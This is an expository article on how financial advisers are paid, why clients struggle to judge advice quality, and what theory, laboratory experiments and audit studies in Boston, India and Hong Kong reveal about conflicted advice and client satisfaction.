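# Client satisfaction with financial advisers versus investment returns

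## How financial advice is paid for and why clients find it hard to judge

Financial advisers are people or firms that recommend investments to households, most often for retirement. Many clients trust their advisers, recommend them to friends and stay with them for years, even when the advice costs them money. Economists and regulators have tried to measure how closely clients' ratings of advice match its benefit to them, using theory, field experiments, account records, surveys and laboratory work. The same question now arises for AI assistants that discuss users' money, because developers often judge them by whether users approve of their answers.

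No law in the United States defines the title "financial adviser". In *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (American Economic Association, 2024), an interview, the economist Mark Egan explained that most people who use the title are brokers, whose main business is carrying out trades and for whom advice is incidental. Others are investment adviser representatives, whose main business is giving advice. Sokobin (2026), in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, counted 331,802 people registered as both at the end of 2025, compared with 307,921 registered only as brokers and 94,562 only as advisers. (FINRA is the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.) A person with both registrations can switch legal roles from one recommendation to the next.

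According to InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026), investment advisory firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, managed money for 61 million individuals in 2025. About 84% of these clients fell below the industry's threshold for being wealthy. In other countries the adviser is often an employee of the client's bank. *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reviews account records that come mostly from banks outside the United States.

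### Three ways of paying

A commission is a payment to the adviser, usually from the company that provides the product, made when the client buys the product or for as long as the client holds it. A mutual fund pools the money of many investors and invests it for them, and the SEC's *How to Read a Mutual Fund Prospectus* gives an example of one fund sold on two sets of terms. Class A shares carry a 4% charge at purchase, while class C shares carry no charge at purchase but cost an extra 1% every year. On $50,000, that means $2,000 at once or roughly $500 a year, so class C suits a client who will sell within four years and class A suits one who will hold until retirement.

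Commissions are the main source of conflicted advice, meaning advice from someone who earns more if the client picks one product rather than another and so has a reason to recommend it. Audit studies, in which trained people pose as clients, have found many advisers steering them toward costlier funds. Brokers also earn commissions only when their clients buy or sell, as Reuter and Schoar point out, so a broker who reviews a sound portfolio and advises its owner to leave it alone earns nothing.

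Under the percentage-of-assets model, advisers charge a yearly fee on everything they manage instead of being paid per sale. At 1%, an account of $500,000 brings in $5,000 a year. *Asset-based fees remain dominant, fixed and hourly models gaining ground among RIAs* (InvestmentNews, 2025) reports the argument of the Investment Adviser Association, the firms' trade body, that this aligns the two sides because the adviser's pay rises with the client's investments. The incentive is weak, however. If the adviser cuts the account's other costs by half a percentage point, the client keeps an extra $2,500 in the first year, and the adviser's next annual fee rises by $25. If the adviser instead persuades the client to move another $250,000 from a workplace retirement plan, the fee rises by $2,500, whether or not the workplace plan was the better place for the money. The same conflict arises when a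 client asks whether to pay off a mortgage, because using money from the account would reduce the adviser's fee.

A flat fee is a set price for a financial plan, an hour of work or a year of advice. The adviser earns the same whichever product the client buys, which removes the conflict of interest over products. As with any professional's bill, an hourly adviser still gains from extra hours, and one on a yearly retainer gains from doing little. Flat fees are also harder to sell because clients see them. Reuter and Schoar note that people with a limited understanding of finance may not realise that advice cannot be free, and that advisers who would prefer to state their prices plainly may then have to hide them to compete with those who hide theirs.

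How common each model is depends on whom one counts. *NAPFA raises the bar on fee-only fiduciary advice* (Almazora, 2026) reports that among SEC-registered adviser firms in 2025, 95.5% offered a percentage-of-assets fee, 49.8% offered a fixed or hourly fee, and 1.9% offered commissions. Those figures cover advisory firms and leave out people who work only as brokers. Cerulli, a research firm that also covers brokers, reports in *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025) that the average adviser gets 72.4% of revenue from percentage fees and 23% from commissions. Commissions are declining on both counts but have not disappeared. The labels are also easy to confuse. A "fee-only" adviser, as the professional association NAPFA defines the term, accepts payment only from the client, while a "fee-based" adviser can usually take commissions as well.

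American law sets three standards for people who give financial advice. The older rule for brokers, suitability, required a recommendation to suit the client's circumstances. *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry*, by ideas42, criticises this guideline as vague. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation and not to put their own interest first (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*). Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to look out for the client's best interest throughout the relationship.

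Sources disagree about how much the standards for brokers and investment advisers differ in practice. Egan still treats brokers as subject to a lower standard, but SEC staff wrote in their *Staff Bulletin* on the two duties that they generally yield substantially similar results. The staff added that a firm must always consider cost but cannot meet its duty simply by recommending the cheapest option. Retirement plans have their own test for who counts as a fiduciary. In March 2026 the US Department of Labor returned to a 1975 definition after courts threw out a broader one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, an adviser is now a fiduciary only when the advice is regular and both sides agree that it will be the primary basis for the decisions, so a one-off recommendation can fall outside the definition.

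### What a costly fund does to savings

Most disputes about advice quality concern the choice between index funds and actively managed funds. An index fund holds a whole market, such as all large American companies, in proportion to size, so it needs nobody to pick investments. An actively managed fund employs managers who try to pick better investments, usually for a higher fee. The expense ratio is the percentage of a fund's assets that goes on its costs each year. The fund deducts this before reporting its return, so the client never receives a bill.

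Investors who hold the whole market through index funds earn the market's return, less a small cost. Everyone else, taken together, holds what is left, which is also the whole market, so they earn the same return before costs and a lower one after their higher costs. Some active managers will beat the market in any given period, but active managers as a group cannot. The MIT economist Antoinette Schoar summarized the professional consensus at a forum in 2015, saying that finance research suggests the average investor should choose low-cost index funds.

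A cost of one percentage point a year sounds small but adds up to a large sum over a working life. A $100,000 portfolio that grows at 6% a year is worth 100,000 × 1.06³⁰, or about $574,000, after 30 years. If costs reduce that growth to 5%, the portfolio is worth about $432,000, which is $142,000, or a quarter, less. Roughly $66,000 of the difference is fees, and the other $76,000 is growth those fees would have earned had they stayed in the account. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* gives a milder example, in which $100,000 grows at 4% a year for 20 years and a yearly fee of 1% leaves the investor nearly $30,000 worse off than a fee of 0.25%.

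A portfolio of shares will usually outgrow one of government bonds but fall much further in a bad year, so a fair comparison of their returns has to account for risk. A risk-adjusted return is a portfolio's return minus what a low-cost portfolio of the same risk would have earned. If an advised account made 6% in a period when a mixture of index funds and safe bonds with the same ups and downs made 7%, its risk-adjusted return was minus one percentage point, although its owner made money.

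A dominated product leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome. For example, if two index funds hold the same shares in the same proportions, but one has an expense ratio of 0.1% and the other 0.8%, the second will return less whatever the market does. Most products with high fees are not dominated, because an actively managed fund might get lucky. A broker can defend selling such a fund by saying that it might have done better, but cannot defend selling a dominated product that way. Reuter and Schoar cite Egan's work on dominated bonds that brokers had an incentive to sell.

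None of this shows whether a given client would have been better off without the adviser. Reuter and Schoar stress that harm must be measured against what the client would otherwise have done, which a researcher may have no good way of knowing. If the saver above would otherwise have left the $100,000 in a bank account at 3%, it would have grown to about $243,000 after 30 years. The adviser's costly portfolio leaves this person $189,000 ahead of the bank account and $142,000 behind the cheap fund.

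### Why returns teach the client so little

Clients who compare results year after year may still not notice that a costly portfolio lags, and so may not leave, because a gap of one percentage point a year is small compared with the normal ups and downs of the market.

Suppose a costly portfolio trails a cheap one by an average of 1 point a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5 points. After T years, the client's observed average gap has a standard error, or margin of chance, of 5 / √T points. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference starts to look like more than luck at two standard errors. Setting 1 = 2 × 5 / √T gives T = (2 × 5)² = 100 years.

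Even 100 years would be too short for half of all clients, because an average run of luck only just reaches the threshold by then. Within a lifetime, results often favour the costly portfolio. If the yearly gaps are independent and follow a bell curve, it beats the cheap one in 42% of single years. It is still ahead for about 26% of clients after ten years and about 14% after thirty. Those clients could look back on decades of statements and wrongly conclude that their adviser was worth the money.

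The 100-year figure assumes that the gap between the two portfolios' returns has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. When two portfolios hold nearly the same investments, the gap barely varies and a fee shows up quickly. With a standard deviation of half a point, one year is enough. Clients can also learn what a fund charges without waiting for returns, because American funds must publish a standard table of fees. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the subject explains that a fund with higher costs must perform better than a cheaper one to give the investor the same return. A client can know the cost from the first day, but not whether better performance will make up for it. To use this information, though, a client has to know that cheaper funds exist and that past returns are a poor reason to pay more, and people who know this have less need of an adviser.

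Most clients also have less information than the calculation assumes. It uses both sets of returns, but an account statement shows only the client's own. In a rising market, a portfolio that grows 5% a year looks like a success, and the statement doesn't show that the owner might have earned 6%.

### Credence goods

Economists call services such as financial advice credence goods, a term that Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A buyer can judge a shirt by looking at it and a restaurant meal by eating it, but cannot check the quality of a credence good even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example. The driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still have reason to worry after the bill is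 settled, because they may have paid for work that nobody did or that nobody needed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute the problem to the fact that the expert can typically see what the customer needs and the customer cannot.

Financial advice fits the description well, and *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) bases its account of the industry on it. Powell (2024), in *What financial advice and car repairs have in common*, quotes the paper's observation that the ignorance that sends people to an adviser also prevents them from telling a competent adviser from an incompetent one. Clients are worse off than drivers in one respect, because a driver at least finds out whether the car starts, while the results of a retirement portfolio arrive decades later and reflect market movements as well as the quality of the advice.

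The fit is not perfect, however, because an expert can often check the quality of advice that the client cannot judge. Given the client's details and the recommendation, an expert can see at once that a fund is expensive or that half the money is in a single company, without waiting thirty years for the results. This makes research on the subject possible.

### Four things that studies measure

Much confusion about whether advice "works" comes from studies that measure different things. One such measure is realised return, which is what the account earned. It matters most to the client, but for any one client it depends mostly on luck.

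Advice quality is how good a recommendation was when the adviser gave it, judged by cost, diversification (how widely it spreads the money) and fit to the client. An adviser who puts a 70-year-old's entire savings into one technology company has given bad advice, even if the shares later double. The SEC's staff also assess compliance with the legal duties as of the time of the recommendation. Schoar (2015) argued that this approach is also fair to advisers, who should be legally accountable for whether their advice was sound when they gave it but should not face lawsuits merely because the market fell.

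Satisfaction is what clients report, whether as ratings, trust, or willingness to return to the adviser or recommend them to others. It can include benefits that don't appear in account records, such as sleeping better because a trusted person is looking after one's savings. A review by RAND, the American research institute, found evidence that advisers act opportunistically to their clients' detriment. It cautioned, however, that the studies generally could not account for such intangible benefits, or for differences between people who seek advice and those who do not. A satisfied client with a poor portfolio is therefore not necessarily mistaken, but satisfaction alone does not show whether they are.

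Retention measures whether clients keep their money with an adviser, not what they think of the adviser. Firms like it because it is easy to count and their income depends on it. But a client may stay out of contentment or habit, or because leaving is expensive. Selling investments to move elsewhere can bring a tax bill, and variable annuities, insurance products that many advisers sell on commission, usually carry a surrender charge on withdrawals in the first six to eight years.

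## Theories of why clients stay with costly advisers

Economists have three main explanations for why people stay with advisers who cost them money. Clients may be buying peace of mind, advisers on commission may be misleading them, or adviser and client may share the same mistaken beliefs about investing. Each explanation predicts satisfied clients whose returns trail a cheap index portfolio, but the explanations differ on whether that satisfaction is a sign that the client has benefited.

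### Clients buy peace of mind

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) argues that many people are too anxious to take investment risk alone and would leave their money in the bank without an adviser. In this theory, a trusted adviser makes the risk bearable, much as a trusted doctor does with a treatment, even if the advice is generic and expensive. The trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising. This would explain why many clients pay an adviser on top of fund fees, even though mutual funds trail the market after fees by about 0.67 percentage points a year in one estimate the paper cites. It would also explain why advisers mostly advertise trust and experience instead of past results.

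In the model, a client splits savings between a safe account and a risky portfolio and judges the result by the formula

u = E(c) − (a/2) × Var(c)

where E(c) is the client's expected wealth, Var(c) is its variance (how widely the outcome could vary) and a is how much that uncertainty troubles the client. Economists usually treat a as a fixed trait. Here it depends on who manages the money. It is lowest with the adviser the client trusts most, higher with any other, and infinite when the client invests alone.

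A client puts a share x of savings into an adviser's portfolio, whose return has variance V and is expected to exceed the safe rate by R. The adviser charges a yearly fee f. The client gains x(R − f) in expected return and loses (a/2)x²V in worry, where a measures how strongly risk worries the client. The best choice is x = (R − f)/(aV), which leaves the client better off than with the safe account by (R − f)²/(2aV).

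Trust also determines the fee. Two advisers offer the same portfolio, and half the clients prefer each. For a client who switches to the other adviser, worry rises from a to a/τ, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the client trusts the other adviser. Values of τ are spread evenly between 1 − θ and 1, so a larger θ means that clients are more attached to their own adviser. If both advisers charge f and one raises the fee slightly, that adviser earns more on each dollar, but every client invests less and some leave. The fee settles where the proportional gain equals the two proportional losses:

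1/f = 1/(R − f) + 2/(θ(R − f))

Solving this gives f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2. If clients trust both advisers equally, θ is 0 and competition drives the fee down to cost, which is zero in the model. If θ is 1, the fee is a quarter of the expected return above the safe rate. The general level of worry, a, drops out because an adviser's pricing power depends on how much worse the client would feel with somebody else. The fee also rises with R, which fits the higher fees managers charge on riskier funds.

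Suppose a client has $100,000, shares are expected to return 6 points more than a savings account with a standard deviation of 20 points (so V is 0.04), θ is 0.5 and a is 2.5. The fee is then 1%, and the client puts $50,000 into shares. After the fee, the client expects to earn $2,500 a year more than in the savings account. The worry of holding shares is equivalent to losing $1,250, so the client is $1,250 a year better off. The same shares in a free index fund would have earned $500 more, and researchers using account records would count that $500 as a loss. Even so, 39% of clients in this example would stay if the other adviser charged nothing.

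If this explanation is right, high satisfaction is evidence of benefit, because clients are paying for relief from worry. That conclusion depends heavily on what clients would do alone. Gennaioli and colleagues assume that unadvised clients take no risk, but say their results only require clients to take more risk with an adviser than without one. Taking more risk does not guarantee that clients are better off, though. In the example, someone who would have put more than about 42% of their savings into a free index fund unaided would do better without the adviser, who raises the share only to 50% and charges for it.

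### Relief that rests on a false belief

The strongest objection is that the client may feel calm only because they wrongly believe the adviser can beat the market. That is harder to count as a benefit than feeling less anxious about a risk they understand.

The authors raise this objection and reply that even misplaced trust gets clients into investments with higher expected returns than they would have dared to choose alone, and spares them worry. They concede that it can also lead clients to take too much risk, and they do not work the case out in full. Their formula implies that clients with misplaced trust are better off than with a savings account only if the risk would feel no more than twice as bad as it does now if they saw it clearly.

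Experiments have tried to separate comfort from false belief as reasons clients stay. Germann, Loos and Weber (2018), in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, had 114 people, nearly all students, play a game in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Each participant then invested through two managers, knowing how much each had sent back in the game. Both managers offered the same risky asset, but the more generous one charged 1.5% and the other 0.75%. Participants still invested about 17 percentage points more of their money in the risky asset with the more generous manager.

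After the experiment, 66 participants said that trustworthy managers could deliver better performance, although the design ruled this out. The gap between the two managers was 18.5 points among these participants and 14.2 points among the 36 who rejected the idea. The false belief therefore enlarged the effect but was not necessary for it. The published version, *Trust and delegated investing* (Germann, Mertes and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusion. However, the average participant earned about €6, so the experiment involved little of the worry that a retirement portfolio can cause.

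Agnew, Gropper and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Organizational Trust on Investors' Expectations and Allocations*, found that trust in a firm can create false beliefs about its funds. They asked American savers to divide a hypothetical retirement account among index funds. Each fund came in two versions, one unbranded and one carrying a firm's name. Some savers saw the name of a highly trusted firm, and others saw that of a less trusted one. Savers put 65% of their money into the highly trusted firm's funds, compared with 42% for the less trusted firm's. They also thought the less trusted firm's funds were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to lose money and would return 2 to 3 points less, although the funds were financially identical.

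The researchers found that trust still shifted allocations by 5 to 13 points after they allowed for those mistaken expectations, as the peace-of-mind theory predicts. Trust changed knowledgeable savers' choices but barely changed their expectations, whereas it affected less knowledgeable savers more through false expectations. The objection is therefore strongest for people who know little about finance, the clients the theory is mainly about.

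### Why advisers cater to mistaken beliefs

Gennaioli and colleagues also consider clients who misjudge returns, for example by expecting whatever has just risen to keep rising. The fee formula is the same, except that R is now the return the client expects. Clients also invest more when they expect higher returns, so the adviser's income grows with the square of the expected return.

Suppose that after a good run in the market the client above expects shares to beat the savings account by 9 points, when the true figure is still 6. The fee rises from 1% to 1.5%, the client moves $75,000 into shares, and the adviser's income goes up from $500 to $1,125 a year. An adviser who corrected the mistake would lose $625 a year. Catering to the mistake makes the client more satisfied, because the arrangement now seems worth about $2,800 a year after allowing for worry, but its true worth has fallen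 from $1,250 to about $560.

The same logic gives firms a reason to sell many specialised funds. A client who is excited about technology shares will buy too much of a technology fund and pay more for it, so the firm earns more than it would from a single balanced portfolio.

An adviser who resisted the fashion might gain later, because good results would look like skill and attract clients. This works when clients are willing to switch advisers. In the model, if clients trust all advisers equally, fees are zero and an adviser loses nothing by going against the crowd, so advisers never all cater to the fashion. If clients never leave, all advisers cater to it whenever they are impatient enough or returns reveal too little about skill. The 100-year calculation in the previous section showed that returns reveal very little. The full model could be solved only for these two extremes, though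 a simplified version gave similar conditions for cases in between.

### Commissions and clients who do not see them

A client can also be satisfied because they do not know how the adviser is paid. Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, ask why clients so often pay for advice through commissions, which bias it, instead of paying directly.

In their model, an adviser estimates the probability q that a product suits a client. Selling it earns a commission t. If the client ends up with the wrong choice, the adviser loses an amount ρ through complaints, fines, lost business or a bad conscience. Recommending the product is worth t − (1 − q)ρ to the adviser and advising against it is worth −qρ, so the adviser recommends it whenever q is above

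q* = 1/2 − t/(2ρ)

Without a commission, the adviser recommends the product when it is more likely than not to suit the client. If a bad match costs the adviser $1,000, a $600 commission leads the adviser to recommend the product even when the chance that it suits the client is as low as 20%. With a commission of $1,000 or more, the adviser recommends it to every client and has no reason to learn anything about them.

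Wary clients infer that a commission exists even if they do not see it, and they refuse to pay more than the advice is worth. Firms then earn most by making the advice as valuable as possible, which can still involve a modest commission. If a product suits few people, an adviser who gains nothing from a sale can advise against it without asking many questions. A commission gives the adviser a reason to find out which clients it does suit. Wary clients may therefore get slightly biased but better-informed advice, and on average they are no worse off than they would be without advice.

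Naive clients believe that the cutoff for recommending a product is always one half, even when the adviser earns a commission. Suppose such a client expects a 40% chance of being told to buy, but the commission makes the real chance 80%. If the firm raises the product's price by $100, the client expects to pay $40 more on average and will accept the change if the upfront charge for advice falls by $40. The firm collects $80 more on average, for a net gain of $40. It can keep gaining by raising the price and cutting the upfront charge until that charge reaches zero and the advice looks free.

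Naive clients pay for the adviser's commission through higher product prices, and some also buy products that do not suit them. Naive clients end up worse off than if they had never sought advice, at least when advisers have little to lose from a bad sale. How the product company and the adviser divide the proceeds depends on their bargaining power.

Competition only partly protects naive clients. It lowers product prices, which reduces commissions and bias. But Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) argue in *Financial Advice* that a firm that charges openly for good advice cannot match the apparent value of free advice. Even if competition returns all profits to clients, they still lose from unsuitable purchases. Wary clients can protect naive ones when a firm has to make everyone the same offer. If the firm can make two offers, wary clients choose paid advice with cheaper products, and naive clients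 choose free advice with more expensive ones.

There is evidence that many real clients are naive. The same article cites a survey of 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe, more than half of whom thought their adviser, or the staff of the company selling the product, gave completely independent advice. Naivety can also affect whether clients stay. Clients who feel sure a product is right for them put no value on the right to cancel it, so they have little reason to object to a surrender charge that may later keep them from leaving.

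If clients are misled, high satisfaction is not evidence that they benefit, because it reflects an inflated idea of what they are getting. Wary clients' ratings are more informative, so a researcher would want to know whether clients understood how their adviser was paid before relying on their satisfaction scores.

### Adviser and client share the same mistakes

Some advisers may be mistaken about what is good for their clients, whereas an adviser who caters to clients or chases commissions knows, or could know, that the client would do better elsewhere. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invest their own money as they advise their clients to, and continue to do so after leaving the industry.

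An adviser who sincerely recommends expensive funds is not deceiving the client. A client who is good at judging character will correctly conclude that the adviser is honest, but may wrongly infer that the advice is good. If the client already admires last year's best-performing funds, hearing a professional agree is likely to make the meeting more pleasant. The client's satisfaction is then reasonable evidence that the adviser is sincere, but no evidence that the advice is good.

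Under this explanation, clients' returns should trail the market by more than the adviser's fee, because the shared beliefs also lead to frequent trading and poor diversification. Banning commissions would not be enough to improve the advice, because advisers who believe in expensive funds would keep recommending them and would need different training.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

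Researchers cannot identify the right explanation from ratings and returns alone, but the explanations make different predictions about how advisers and clients behave.

| Observation | Peace of mind | Misled clients | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product stops paying commission | Advice barely changes | Advisers recommend it less | Advice barely changes |
| The adviser's own savings | No clear prediction | Cheaper funds than the clients hold | The same funds as the clients hold |
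| The client learns the full cost and how the adviser is paid | The client stays for the reassurance | The client trusts the adviser less | The client stays, because the adviser sincerely defends the cost |
| The client has no adviser | The client takes much less risk | The client buys fewer unsuitable products | The client makes similar mistakes alone |

The theory that clients stay for peace of mind is best tested by what they do without an adviser. The theory that advisers mislead clients is best tested by whether recommendations change with commissions when clients' needs have not. The theory that advisers and clients share the same mistakes is best tested by how advisers invest their own money, especially after they have left the industry and no longer need to set an example for clients.

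More than one explanation can apply to the same adviser. An earlier paper, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), found that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves, even though most invested as their clients did. A firm that depends on commissions can also profit from honest mistakes by hiring people who already believe in its products.

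## Audit studies: trained visitors posing as clients

If commissions bias advice, advisers should steer clients with the same needs towards whatever pays the adviser most. Records of real clients are a poor test of this because clients choose their own advisers and differ in ways researchers cannot see. In an audit study, trained visitors called auditors pose as clients. Researchers choose the age, income and investments each auditor presents, and assign auditors to advisers at random. If one kind of client then gets different advice from another, the reason must be a detail the researchers varied.

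### Four portfolios in Boston

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, asked whether advisers correct their clients' mistakes or reinforce them. They hired a mystery-shopping firm, which recruited college-educated men and women who had previously posed as customers of financial companies. The recruits learned basic vocabulary and had to pass a short test that included a question on whether index funds usually charge less than actively managed funds. Between April and August 2008 they made 284 visits to advisers in the Boston area and filled in an online questionnaire after each one.

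Each auditor played a client saving for retirement, either in their early thirties with about $50,000 or in their mid-to-late forties with about $100,000. Auditors used their own family details so they could talk naturally. The researchers gave each client one of four portfolios.

| What the client held | Visits | Sound advice | What paid the adviser best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-chasing: 30% in one industry that had just done well, the rest in an index fund and bonds | 103 | Spread the money more widely | Agree, and sell more funds of that kind |
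| Employer stock: 30% in the employer's shares, the rest in an index fund and bonds | 62 | Sell most of the employer's shares | Sell the shares and reinvest the money |
| Index funds: cheap funds holding American shares and bonds | 49 | Change little, perhaps adding foreign shares | Replace them with actively managed funds |
| Cash: everything in a bank deposit | 70 | Invest part of it cheaply | Invest it in costly funds |

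An adviser who agreed with every client would have approved of the first three portfolios, and one who cared only about the client would have approved of only the index funds. An adviser who cared only about their own income would have encouraged the return-chasing client and tried to move the other two clients into different investments.

The researchers estimated what some of these mistakes cost. They assumed that the stock market returns 6 points a year more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 20%, and that a single company's shares have the same expected return but a standard deviation of 50%. Holding 30% of a portfolio in the employer's shares then adds nothing to the client's expected return but raises the portfolio's standard deviation to about 24%. At that level of risk, the client could have expected about 7.3 points above the safe rate from the market as a whole,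 so the mistake costs about 1.3 points a year, or just over $1,000 on $80,000. Swapping index funds for average actively managed ones would cost about one point a year.

Advisers recommended actively managed funds in 142 visits and index funds in only 21. They mentioned some fees without being asked in 160 visits, but many played the fees down, for example by saying that 2% was not much by industry standards. One adviser recommended that an auditor with $50,000 divide it equally among four funds that charged between 4.25% and 5.75% at purchase, which would have cost $2,625 on the first day.

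Advisers were 28 percentage points less likely to encourage the client with index funds to invest more in the same way than to encourage the return-chasing client. For the client with employer stock, the gap was 17 points. Advisers were also 40 points more likely to argue against adding to the index portfolio, even though they were about 20 points more likely to react positively when they first saw it. An adviser might therefore praise a client's low-cost portfolio and then recommend changing it.

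Despite these gaps, advisers rarely encouraged any client's current strategy, even return-chasing. In the 206 visits with recorded answers, they encouraged the current strategy 27 times and suggested changing it 139 times. Combined with the estimated gaps, these totals imply that advisers encouraged about a quarter of return-chasers and suggested changes to more than half. They also imply that advisers suggested changes to nearly all the clients with index funds, the portfolio that least needed changing.

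This is consistent with advisers caring about fees, but also with their sincerely believing in active management, like the Canadian advisers who bought the same funds for themselves. Mullainathan and colleagues note that finding out how much incentives matter would take a larger sample of fee-only advisers, who were still a minority and would have charged for each visit.

On average, advisers recommended putting 66% of the money into shares, 24% into bonds and 9% into cash, with a substantial part abroad. On the researchers' assumption about share returns, a client who moved $80,000 from a bank deposit into this mix could expect to earn about $3,200 a year more. The client would also pay roughly $800 a year extra for actively managed funds, plus any sales charges. That could be worthwhile for someone who would never have moved the money without an adviser. Audit studies cannot show how many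 clients are like that, because auditors play scripted roles.

### Would the auditors go back?

The Boston study's only measure of satisfaction was whether auditors said, after each visit, that they would go back to the adviser with their own money. A June 2010 draft of *The Market for Financial Advice* reports that they said yes after 200 visits (about 70%) and no after 84. Advisers recommended index funds in only 21 visits, so at least 179 of the 200 favourable answers came after visits with no such recommendation. The auditors had trained for the job and probably knew more about fund costs than many real clients do.

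The 70% figure may be a mistake, however, because another row in the same table has identical counts of 200 yes and 84 no. That row records whether the adviser asked how many children the client had. Even if the true rate for both questions were about 70%, the counts would match exactly only about 4% of the time. Somebody may have copied one row into the other, in which case either could be wrong. The figure can't be checked against the draft's discussion of its results or the abstract of the March 2012 version, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, because neither mentions the auditors' willingness to return. It is therefore too uncertain to rely on heavily.

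In 84 visits, advisers refused to give specific advice until the auditor had transferred money to them. This count comes from auditors' free-text comments, so it would miss any refusal that an auditor did not write down. In the 128 visits the researchers could analyse, advisers were 38 percentage points more likely to refuse women than men. Refusing protects advisers from people who want free advice and then invest alone. But it also means that clients have to choose an adviser before seeing any specific advice, based only on things like the adviser's manner, questions and reputation.

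Mullainathan and colleagues leave open how people judge the quality of advice. They say answering this would require a different kind of study, with potential investors as subjects.

### Insurance agents in India

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained auditors to agents in India's life insurance market, where dominated products are common. The auditors expressed interest in a policy and asked for a recommendation. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, strictly dominated policies that paid high commissions. Such policies never beat the alternatives that dominate them, whereas the costly funds that Boston advisers recommended might have beaten cheaper ones.

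A whole life insurance policy can be dominated by a combination of term insurance and saving. Whole life insurance includes saving and pays out whenever the holder dies, while term insurance covers a set number of years and pays nothing if the holder outlives them. For example, a whole life policy might cost 10,000 rupees a year for 30 years and pay 500,000 rupees at death, while a 30-year term policy offers the same payment for 2,000 rupees a year. A buyer could choose the term policy and save the other 8,000 rupees a year in a bank at 6%. If the buyer dies during the 30 years, the family gets 500,000 rupees plus the savings. If the buyer survives, the savings will have grown to about 630,000 rupees, more than the whole life policy will ever pay.

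Anagol and colleagues found that agents seemed to aim for the largest premiums, and so the largest commissions. In the example above, an agent who earns the same percentage on both policies makes five times as much from whole life insurance. In a policy memo, the Indian research centre IFMR LEAD (2011) described the work as three related experiments. In the first set of 299 audits, agents recommended unit-linked plans, which combine insurance with an investment in the markets and paid substantially higher commissions.

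The agents also supported what uninformed clients already believed, even when it was wrong. This makes sense as a sales method, since a client who is told they were right has little reason to try another agent. But clients who arrive with a mistaken belief, and so have the most to gain from advice, leave with that belief strengthened. Boston advisers were more selective. They disagreed with most clients who held index funds, although those clients were right, and were most likely to support clients who wanted to chase returns.

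Catering to clients also makes it harder for better advisers to survive. In a statement to Congress published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats, Schoar argued that when many clients know little about finance, honest advisers may struggle to compete with those who attract clients with exaggerated claims.

A change in Indian regulation allowed the researchers to see what happened when agents had to disclose their commissions to clients. The rule took effect on 1 July 2010, according to *Insurance Agents*, a newsletter entry on the study (Plausibly Exogenous, 2025), and applied only to life insurance linked to shares. Anagol and colleagues reported in a 2013 version of their paper that agents responded by recommending other products that also paid high commissions but required no disclosure.

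Clients' needs did not change on that date, so something else must have changed the advice. Agents who sincerely thought share-linked policies were best could have kept recommending them and disclosed the commission. Their switch suggests they expected clients to object once they knew, which supports the theory that advisers profit when clients do not see how advisers are paid. Some agents may only have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation or extra paperwork. Either way, disclosure on one product moved the conflict of interest to another. Laboratory experiments have since tested how clients themselves react to disclosure.

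### Men and women in Hong Kong

For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent undercover men and women in 2018 and 2019 to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that advised ordinary investors. The auditors said they wanted to invest for retirement and asked for specific products. They followed a script that made them seem confident or unsure, willing or unwilling to take risks, and interested mainly in local or international investments.

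The researchers graded advice by diversification. They could not grade it by cost, as other studies do, because only three funds in Hong Kong tracked the broad market. They counted advice as poor if it consisted only of individual risky securities, such as shares in single companies, or only of local ones. Both expose the client to extra risk without extra expected return. Even a client who wants a lot of risk has no reason to follow such advice, because they can get that risk from a diversified portfolio of riskier shares.

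By this test, 38% of visits ended with a recommendation to buy only individual risky securities, and 39% with a recommendation to buy only local ones. Securities firms, which carry out trades themselves and keep the whole trading commission, recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits. Financial planning firms did so in 25%. They have to pass trades to outside brokers and keep only part of the trading commission, but they also earn commissions on a wider range of products that clients hold for longer. Advisers in both groups had passed the same licensing exam, so the gap is more likely to come from how they earn money than from ignorance. But the firms also attract different clients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay as cleanly as random assignment would.

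Securities firms gave men and women similar advice. Planning firms gave better advice on average, but they were more likely to give poor advice to women than to men, especially to women who seemed confident, willing to take risks or interested in local investments. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a model in which an adviser has two conflicting aims. The adviser wants to sell several individual securities instead of one diversified fund, because more trades bring more commission. The adviser also wants to recommend something that fits the client's apparent tastes, because clients who dislike their advice do not come back. The adviser can safely do both unless the client knows enough about finance to recognise poor advice and leave.

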